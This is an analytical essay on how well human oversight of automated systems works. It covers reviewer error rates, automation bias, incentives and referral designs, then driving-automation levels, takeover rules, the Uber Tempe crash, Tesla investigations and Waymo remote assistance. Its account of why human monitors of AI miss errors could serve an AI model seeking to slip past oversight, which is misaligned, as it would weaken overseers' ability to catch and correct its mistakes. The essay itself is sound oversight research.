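With a planned strike, *A* is the death of civilians and *B* is often a delay or a lost opportunity, so the check can be worthwhile even when the machine is seldom wrong. With an incoming rocket, *B* is enormous because stopping a correct interception may kill the people underneath, and there are only seconds to decide. Under the same inequality, a commander's approval can therefore be worthwhile for each planned attack but do more harm than good for each interception. The inequality is hard to apply in war because nobody knows *e* or *d* very well. A commander who sees only the machine's summary of a target also can't correct what the summary leaves out.

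On the video app, a reviewer paid €18 an hour who spends ten seconds on each clip costs 5 cents per clip. If a bad clip wastes a tenth of a cent of a viewer's time, the review costs more than it saves, even if every clip is bad and she catches them all. Review can be worthwhile if she checks changes to the ranking software instead. Suppose a change affects a trillion choices, and a harmful change costs viewers a thousandth of a cent per choice, or €10 million. If one change in ten is harmful and reviewers catch half of those, reviewing a change avoids €500,000 of harm on average, minus what viewers lose when reviewers block a good one. That could justify a fairly large team, if someone can measure the harm.

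### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In these examples, *d* is a fixed property of the reviewer, but in practice it depends partly on the machine and probably falls as the machine improves.

Bainbridge drew on "vigilance" experiments from around 1950, in which people watched for rare signals. She concluded that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore needed alarms, which raised the question of who would notice a broken one. Making operators keep a written log didn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

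Bainbridge also saw a problem that better attention wouldn't fix. If engineers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no sound way to tell which decisions to reject. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. The operator also loses skill because he no longer runs the plant by hand, yet he has to take over exactly when something unusual is happening. Bainbridge thought the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have.

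Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, summarise a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who described two kinds of mistakes that people make with automated advice. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In a commission error, she follows advice that is wrong. Both lower *d* because the machine's error goes uncorrected. Researchers have since found similar lapses among drivers and radiologists.

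*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test whether people and AI do better together. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two combined. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what a reviewer does. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

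People working with AI outperformed people working alone by an effect size of 0.64, which is fairly large. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

Two tasks in their sample show how this happens. When people and an AI judged whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the pair 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the pair 90%. By the error formula, the people judging hotel reviews must have changed more than 5% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones, even if they corrected none of its errors. The people judging birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors.

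Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, this time using AI agents to search the literature and extract the data. From 1,955 results in 420 papers, nearly all of them new, they found that people working with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results where the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, the combination was 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The earlier experiments, which used very different AI, showed the same pattern.

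These averages do not prove that people grow less watchful as machines improve, because a reviewer whose *d* and *f* never changed would produce a similar pattern. A better machine leaves her fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil. Studies of effort provide more direct evidence. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people worked less hard on a case when the AI's prediction was confident. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but its direction fits the older vigilance research.

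Checking less when errors are rare can be reasonable. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer, and it too checked more when told that the error rate was higher. The problem arises when a reviewer cuts her effort by more than the machine's improvement justifies. In Qi and Wang's mathematical model of this, a better AI can make the joint result worse if people overrate it. In the invented example above, cutting the machine's error rate from 10% to 5% would leave more errors than before if *d* fell from 60% to below 22%.

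Pay doesn't easily fix this. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) builds on a 2025 result by Bastani and Cachon about reviewers whose pay depends on the accuracy of the final output. Suppose a careful reviewer corrects 60% of the machine's errors and a careless one corrects none. If the machine errs 10% of the time, care raises final accuracy by 6 percentage points. If it errs 0.1% of the time, care adds only 0.06 points, so the bonus for a correct result has to be a hundred times as large to make the same care worthwhile. As the machine's error rate approaches zero, the cost of keeping the reviewer careful with such bonuses rises without limit.

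In the model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), reviewers learn from the AI's failures in the cases they work through themselves, and lose skill on the cases they don't. To keep their skill, they must work through at least a share γ/(φπ + γ) of cases, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much they learn from a failure and γ is how fast unused skill fades. If φ is 1 and γ is 0.01, the required share rises from about 9% when the AI fails one time in ten to 50% when it fails one time in a hundred and 91% when it fails one time in a thousand. For radiology, the paper estimates that the share is above 90%. Few hospitals would buy software that left their radiologists with that much of the work. Bainbridge reached a milder conclusion, that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on operator training.

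Volume can overwhelm even a reviewer who keeps her skill and attention. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because applicants use AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Each review is more accurate, but the agency approves 50% more harmful applications.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms (Green, 2021). Using evidence of this kind, he found that the policies rely on an ability that people mostly lack. People accept bad advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse. In terms of the formula, the policies depend on a high *d* and a low *f*, but neither tends to hold in the experiments. Green also cites Parasuraman and Manzey's finding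 that automation bias persists after training.

He argues that such policies can do harm as well as fail to help. The promise of a human overseer reassures the public, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, and when the algorithm goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title term for reassuring the public this way, by analogy with greenwashing. They also note that some European data-protection rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency may escape those duties by adding a reviewer who changes nothing.

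Green would not let agencies assume that human oversight works. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight is effective. The public would then review that evidence democratically, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

It seems right, within limits, that whoever proposes a human check should have to show that it works. A drug company has to show a regulator that a new drug works before selling it, and there is no obvious reason to treat a human check differently.

 

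But Green's evidence doesn't show that every check fails. The reviewers in Michigan seem to have prevented many false accusations, and the people judging birds improved on a decent AI. Defenders of oversight can accept most of what Green says and reply that reviewers fail under particular conditions, which an organisation can change.

### Better screens and more practice

An obvious way to improve a human check is to change what the reviewer sees. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of AI agents. A redesigned screen spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but they felt more confident while their accuracy hardly changed, which is a poor result for a safety measure.

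In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants checked whether requests for default judgments met the legal requirements. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never answered a lawsuit. Participants' accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher with an AI assistant, and they spent about a quarter less time on each requirement. The study compared people with and without the tool, so it doesn't show that a human reviewer improves on the software alone.

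Practice may help more than screens do. Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers the results of the first three tasks, and participants then fixed 51% of the hidden defects in the next three, up from 28%. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Every participant got the feedback, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the experiment. Knowledge of the work also seemed to matter. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and the six beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference.

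Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulators if that was impossible. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise their own fatigue. These are sensible responses to the half-hour limit, but they take paid time away from the work the AI was supposed to speed up.

### Changing who judges what

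An organisation can also stop showing the reviewer the machine's answer first. In the design that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests on ten datasets, a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides the cases where they disagree. This was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. The second person rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 80% for people who received them as advice, but confirmed more of its correct answers, which made up 77% of the total. The design lowers both *d* and *f*, and when the AI is right that often, the lower *f* prevents more errors than the lower *d* lets through.

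Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) found that results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they warn that this is an association and other features of those experiments may explain it. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, argue on theoretical grounds for involving people earlier. A driver who can only accept or refuse a suggested route has much less influence than one who answers questions along the way about when and why she is travelling. However, involving people earlier makes the outcome harder to predict and explain.

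In selective referral, the software handles the cases in which its confidence is high and refers the doubtful ones to people. Suppose the 1% machine refers 500 of its 10,000 outputs, and these contain 60 of its 100 errors. The error rate among the referred cases is 12%, well above the break-even point, so even the less watchful reviewer helps. She corrects 24 errors and adds about 9, leaving roughly 85 in total, compared with 258 when she reviewed everything. If the software's confidence were no better than chance at identifying errors, the 500 cases would contain 5 errors, and her review would slightly increase the total.

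Agarwal and colleagues found that a policy of this kind worked best in their fact-checking experiment, and that helping people with the AI's predictions added almost nothing to it. The amount of work left for people varies a lot. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's. The rule for releasing answers also matters. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) analyses a set-up in which the AI may try again when an automatic verifier rejects its answer, and an expert is called in only after a set number of attempts. Allowing more attempts reduces referrals to the expert, but answers that pass on a later attempt may differ in quality from those that pass the first time.

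Referral also sends people the cases where they may be least able to help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the AI got right, but by 5 points on those it got wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

### Planted errors

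Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, so that screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would. A hospital or benefits office could similarly plant errors in its AI's output. This would also let an employer pay people for catching errors, even when real ones are rare.

Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. The formula gives her worry some support. To make one output in ten wrong, the operator of the 1% machine would have to add 1,000 planted errors to its 10,000 outputs. If this raised the reviewer's *d* from 40% to 60%, the reviewer would still spoil 198 correct outputs, leaving 238 errors, against 100 with no review. If the planted errors also made her more suspicious of everything, *f* would rise and the result would be worse. Her alertness may also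 fade as quickly as the programmers' did.

Planted cases are more useful for measuring reviewers than for keeping them alert. An organisation can estimate both *d* and *f* within weeks by mixing known errors with outputs it knows to be correct, without telling the reviewer which are which. Green wants agencies to produce this evidence before they rely on a human check, and a legislature could ask for it without deciding in advance whether the check works.

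## Cars whose driver must watch or take over

A driver whose car steers itself oversees it, usually without training for the task. Some features require her to watch the road the whole time. Others let her look away, as long as she can take over when the car signals her to.

### Six levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving features into levels 0 to 5. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by how the person and the system divide the driving, and by which of them is the fallback that takes over when the system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle.

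| Level | What the feature does | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Warns the driver or helps for a moment, as emergency braking does | Driver | Driver |
| **1** | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| **2** | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| **3** | Drives, under set conditions | System | Driver, after a request |
| **4** | Drives, under set conditions | System | System |
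| **5** | Drives wherever a human driver could | System | System |

CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that levels 0 to 2 are driver support and levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. Only levels 3 to 5 have an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated conditions.

A feature's level depends on its design, whatever the driver is doing. EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* notes that a level 2 feature doesn't become level 3 because the driver looks away. The two can look the same from outside, since in both cases a car steers itself along a motorway with someone in the driving seat. But in the moment-to-moment control of the car, the level 2 driver is on the loop throughout, while the level 3 driver is out of the loop until she is asked to take over.

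According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, written after March 2026, Mercedes' Drive Pilot was the only level 3 feature available to American consumers, and only on certain roads in California and Nevada.

### A handover, second by second

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the requirements that "automated lane keeping systems", which are level 3 features for motorways, must meet for approval in countries that apply it. The driver may switch the system on only where the road bans pedestrians and cyclists and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The original version capped the speed at 60 km/h. The cap rose to 130 km/h in January 2023, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself during a safety stop.

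A handover starts when the system detects something it can't deal with for long, such as roadworks, missing lane markings, bad weather or a system fault. It must issue a takeover request as soon as it detects an unexpected event. If it knows about the event in advance, such as the exit where the driver will leave the road, it must issue the request early enough to stop the car before that point if the driver doesn't respond.

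At 130 km/h a car travels 36.1 metres a second. If the driver does nothing during a ten-second warning and the car keeps its speed, it covers about 361 metres before the warning ends.

| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| **0 seconds** | Shows a warning light with a sound or vibration, and cuts off films and games on its own screens | 0 m |
| **4 seconds at the latest** | Escalates the warning, which must now include vibration or a similar physical cue | 144 m |
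| **10 seconds at the earliest** | Starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", with hazard lights on, to bring itself to a halt | 361 m |
| **About 19 seconds** | Stands still, if it brakes at 4 m/s², the most it should normally use | About 524 m |

The car may slow down during the ten seconds, which would shorten these distances. After a severe failure, it may begin stopping immediately.

Ten seconds is far too long for an emergency, and the regulation requires the car to handle emergencies itself. If a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead, it will reach the lorry in about four seconds unless it slows down. To stop in time, it has to brake by itself at a little over 4 m/s², and it must be able to do this at any speed at which it operates. If only braking above 5 m/s² would avoid a collision, the car must make an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary.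 The driver takes over afterwards. This is the main difference from level 2, where the driver is responsible for noticing the lorry.

The regulation also uses two tests of the driver. While the system drives, she must be *available*, meaning in the seat, belted and awake enough to respond. The car must confirm this from at least two signs, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns her and issues the takeover request no more than 15 seconds later. If a driver fell asleep just after passing this test, 30 seconds could pass before the warning, 15 more before the takeover request and another 10 before the car began to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 2 km in that time.

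Taking hold of the wheel normally ends the takeover request only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, with her gaze or head directed at the driving, for instance at the road ahead or the mirrors. But a startled driver can also switch the system off by holding the wheel and braking hard, and the regulation then requires no check on where she is looking. The car may still suppress an input that would cause a collision, and its emergency braking stays on after the handover.

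### Hands on the wheel and awareness of traffic

Experiments on takeovers measure at least two things, and the time for one can be several times the time for the other.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people ride in a simulated car at 70 mph, with and without something to read, and asked them to take over when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control, and were slower when they had been reading. The spread matters more than the average, because a rule that gives drivers ten seconds to take over has to work for the slow ones.

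Drivers can resume control before they are driving well. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off.

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) tested awareness on its own in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* They showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged whether each was going faster or slower than their own. Participants placed the cars more accurately as clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

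These results suggest that ten seconds is enough for most people to get their hands back on the wheel, and roughly enough to learn where the other cars are. It is probably too short to learn how fast those cars are approaching, which a driver needs to know before changing lanes. The results don't transfer exactly to real roads, because people in a simulator can't be hurt and Lu's participants had nothing to do except watch.

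Crashes on real roads also show that drivers can have their hands on the wheel without being aware of a hazard. NHTSA examined crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a level 2 feature that steers and controls speed, ran into scenes where emergency crews were at work. Where video existed, the scene would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds. In eleven crashes with more detailed data, the cars recorded every driver's hands on the wheel, yet none of the drivers took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact.

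### The watcher in the Uber car

Uber intended the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 to drive itself at roughly level 4. Because the software was unfinished, the woman in the driving seat had a level 2 driver's job. She was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and take over in an emergency.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the driver. The sensors detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it never predicted her path. Uber hadn't programmed it to expect people to cross outside a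 crosswalk.

The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold back hard braking for one second in case the alarm was false, and to give the operator time to act. She did not act in that second. By then full braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed the software to brake fully just to make a crash less severe.

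The operator looked down about 6 seconds before impact, towards where she had put her phone, and looked up again with about one second left. She had been streaming a television show for the entire trip and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down.

The NTSB also worked out that, allowing for a curve in the road, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Human oversight could therefore have worked here, unlike in a case where someone steps out a second ahead of the car.

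The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing one. I would put more weight on Uber. Its cars had covered that route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times. Earlier in the same trip, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. Her job was to watch for rare events, which people can't keep doing well for long, and Uber had removed most of what might have kept her attentive. Five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two operators to one. A camera was recording her, but supervisors said they rarely looked at the videos.

 

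Uber had also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, to avoid interference between the two sets of radar. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with that system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them without driver input, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but independent track tests also found that the standard car stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

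When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and left Volvo's automatic braking on. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

### Checking on drivers who have no supervisor

Someone who buys a car with a level 2 feature has no employer to review video of her driving, so any check on her attention has to be built into the car. One method senses hands on the wheel. The other uses a camera to track the driver's eyes and head, and can catch someone who holds the wheel while reading a phone. Even a camera can't show whether a driver who is facing the road is paying attention to it.

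Tesla's Autopilot is the best-documented case. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was on. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these 211 crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes, and more than 10 seconds in 19 of those 59. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked in the last second or not at all.

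These drivers had passed Tesla's engagement checks. NHTSA concluded that the warnings didn't keep people attentive, and called Tesla an outlier among makers of level 2 systems because it combined weak checks with a feature that drivers could use very freely. It also criticised the steering, which resisted a driver's small corrections and then switched off. It objected to the name "Autopilot" as well, because it suggests that the driver isn't in control.

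The figures don't measure how dangerous Autopilot is overall. They leave out drivers who looked up and braked in time, and Tesla receives data mostly on crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. The crash file does show that many drivers missed hazards in plain view while passing the test meant to prevent this.

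Tesla recalled all its US cars with Autopilot in December 2023, conceding that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was mainly stronger controls and alerts. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars (almost 99%) had received it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This completion rate doesn't measure whether drivers now pay attention. NHTSA opened an inquiry into that question after 20 crashes in cars that already had the fix (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). According to Tesla, part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it.

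Two later investigations concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla feature that is still level 2. One, begun in October 2024, deals with sun glare, fog and dust. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage before the agency may seek a recall, covering about 3.2 million cars. In crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect that its vision had deteriorated or alerted the driver too late to react. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, lists nine crashes and raises the possibility that the drivers didn't know they had to intervene. Following a death, the agency is asking Tesla for the time between the loss of visibility, the alert and the moment FSD switches off. UN Regulation 157 sets intervals of this kind in advance for level 3.

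NHTSA opened the other investigation in October 2025 over traffic violations such as running red lights and changing into oncoming lanes. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), it initially covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (18 November 2026), Hill and Parkinson used federal filings to report further deaths. The filings record that a feature was on, which doesn't establish that it caused the crash. Redactions also limit what outsiders can learn from them. Land Line found the same problem with redactions in the glare investigation, where nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page were either fully redacted or requests by Tesla for redaction.

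### Does level 3 ask too much?

The case against level 3 is that it relies on something people do badly. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, the driver is out of practice and has to take over just when something unusual is happening, and she may have been watching a film until then. A level 2 driver who has watched the road throughout at least knows where the other vehicles are. The NTSB points out that automated driving removes the layer of protection that constant human monitoring provides.

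But the driver's supervision is a weak safeguard. The NTSB concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, which level 2 requires them to do for the whole trip. Level 3 instead requires drivers to take over quickly when needed. It isn't obvious that this is harder than constant monitoring, which the Tesla crashes suggest is very hard.

A manufacturer can also reply that the driver is never the final safeguard. The roads have no crossing traffic and, legally, no pedestrians. The car handles emergencies, checks that the driver is awake, and stops itself if she doesn't respond. On this view, missing a request to take over leads to a stop on the hard shoulder, while missing a hazard at level 2 can be fatal.

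I find this reply mostly convincing for the driver who does nothing, although a car that stops in a live motorway lane because no shoulder is free is also a hazard. It is less convincing for the driver who responds badly. A half-aware driver who takes the wheel after six seconds and swings into the next lane loses the protection that a sleeping driver keeps. The conditions are also less narrow in practice than on paper, because people do walk on motorways after a breakdown. The regulation requires the car to avoid a crossing pedestrian only up to 60 km/h. Above that speed, the car only needs strategies to reduce the risk.

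Better data could settle some of this. Regulation 157 requires a recorder that stores the exchanges between the system and the driver, so regulators could count how often drivers miss a request and how often the car has to stop itself, and study what happens in the minute after a takeover. If the stops turn out to be safer than the takeovers, the driver is no longer needed as a safety measure on the motorway. The feature would then be close to level 4, and the driver's role would be to drive the rest of the journey after the motorway.

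## Driverless cars with remote staff

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so the car must stop safely on its own whenever it can't go on. This requirement separates level 4 from level 3. The car can also send questions to staff in an office, who advise it without steering it, which engineers call remote assistance. Since nobody watches each trip, the company has to show that the car is safe before launch and keep checking afterwards.

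The safe stop matters most, because it has to work when no advice arrives. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a reply to questions from the US senator Edward Markey, describes the rule at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries. If nobody answers a lorry's request, for any reason, the lorry must stay safe by itself, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Engineers call the resulting state a "minimal risk condition". Some risk remains, since a stopped vehicle can still be in the way.

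### From the question to the answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The software can't determine which lane they close, so it sends the question to a remote agent. She sees live video from the outside cameras, which she can rewind, and a 3D model of what the software has detected. She might answer that the cones close the left lane. In harder cases she can propose a path or ask the car to use a particular lane.

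While the agent looks, the car keeps driving or waiting based on its own information. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. When advice arrives, the software checks it against what the sensors currently detect. In one case that Waymo filmed, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the agent proposed merging back into the road, and the car did so. If the car can't find a safe way forward, it stays put, and Waymo may send someone to drive it away.

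An agent is therefore in the loop for interpreting the cones, if the car waits for her answer, but out of the loop for braking. Waymo's agents don't monitor cars between requests, so they avoid the prolonged monitoring at which Uber's operator in Tempe failed. But remote assistance is a form of selective referral, so agents miss any mistake a car makes without requesting help.

### Why the delay suits advice but not braking

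On 17 February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The ratio is rough because some cars are always parked or charging and some agents deal with crashes and the police. The median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds to the centres in the United States and 250 to those in the Philippines.

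At 35 mph a car covers 15.6 metres a second. If a picture takes 150 milliseconds to reach an agent and her instruction takes as long to return, the car moves 4.7 metres, or 7.8 metres over the slower link. The agent's own reaction takes much longer. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds". In three seconds the car would travel 47 metres, while full braking at 7 m/s² would stop it in less than 18. Waymo therefore leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car. In the case of the cones, a wait of a few seconds only delays the passengers slightly.

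The staffing ratio depends on the same division of work. If agents had to brake for the cars, each agent could watch only one car, and Waymo would need an agent for every car on the road. Answering questions takes far fewer people. If each answer took 20 seconds of an agent's time, 70 agents could handle 12,600 requests an hour, or about four per car. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars request help, so the agents' spare capacity is unknown.

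### What seven companies told a senator

Markey put 14 questions to seven companies in February 2026. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven refused to reveal how often their staff intervene. Their answers on delay and control differed:

| Company | One-way delay reported | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| **Aurora** | None given | No |
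| **May Mobility** | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | No |
| **Motional** | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back | No |
| **Nuro** | 200 ms | No |
| **Tesla** | None given | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| **Waymo** | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) | No, but staff can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph; never used outside training |
| **Zoox** | 333 ms at worst | No |

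The companies measured these delays. No federal rule sets a limit, and Markey's office objects that each company has in effect set its own. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous, but it found none on how long a delay makes remote *advice* dangerous.

The objection about connection delay seems weak when remote staff only advise the car. An agent needs seconds to understand a scene, so a tenth of a second more or less hardly matters, provided that the car checks the answer against the current state of the road. The objection is stronger for Tesla, whose staff can steer. Tesla says they may take over only when the car is almost stationary and every other option has failed, and that the software caps the speed and checks the connection first. At 10 mph, a car still travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay, which is enough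 to hit someone standing beside the bumper.

Markey's office thinks the public needs the intervention rates to judge how autonomous the cars are. Waymo replied that the number of requests isn't material, because the cars resolve most of them on their own, and that requests per mile have fallen. Motional gave one trend, a drop in the share of its remote interactions that concerned unusual stationary obstacles, from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% now. That share could have dropped whether total requests rose or fell.

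Waymo has a point about the raw count, since a cautious car that asks for help too often may be safer than one that asks too seldom. It would be more useful to know how often an agent's answer changes what the car does, and how often that answer is wrong. Waymo logs and audits every interaction, so it could work out both. An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025, but it examined training, procedures and whether the staff were advising or driving.

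### A wrong answer beside a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came upon a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and state law required traffic in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, records that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved off. Nobody was hurt.

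The car was behaving correctly until it received advice, so in the terms of the error formula, the reviewer turned a correct output into an error. All seven companies assured Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice, and his office says that the incident casts doubt on the claim. The assurance holds only for advice that the car can check against its own sensor data. A car can check whether a suggested path would hit a cyclist that its sensors have detected, but it can't check the answer to a question that it sent because its sensor data was inconclusive.

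Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence played a part. It also criticises Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, who hold only local licences. The agent who made this error was in Michigan, so distance can't explain it, and delay is unlikely to, because the bus was standing still with its arms out. The NTSB is still investigating the cause. A simple safeguard would be to put such questions to two agents and let the car go only if both clear it. If each wrongly clears the car one time in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent, both will do so one time in ten thousand. The car would wait a few seconds longer beside a bus that isn't loading.

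In the Santa Monica crash, by contrast, remote staff acted only after the collision. According to the NTSB, an agent called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb.

### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), it knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks in a city where Waymo ran about 1,000 cars. Waymo had programmed the cars to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes sent a remote agent a confirmation request first.

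Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dead traffic signals that day, but a spike in their requests to remote staff created a backlog. Some cars added to the traffic jams while they waited for answers. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves.

A ratio of staff to cars that works on an ordinary day can fail during a power cut, because cars that usually need help at different times all need it at once. If 1,000 cars had each requested help once every three minutes, they would have sent 20,000 requests an hour. At 20 seconds per answer, the 70 agents on duty worldwide the following February could have answered only 12,600 an hour, even if they had ignored every other city.

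Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. According to a comment published by Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free one car before another could move. That is difficult if remote staff treat every car as a separate case.

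The outage also shows the limits of the safe stop. Stopping is reasonable when one car on an ordinary street can't handle a situation, but hundreds of stopped cars can delay fire engines. Even a single car can be a problem. At the scene of a shooting in Austin, a police officer had to move one. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that he needed about 30 seconds to get in and nearly a minute, while talking to Waymo's staff, to switch off the automation and drive the car into a garage.

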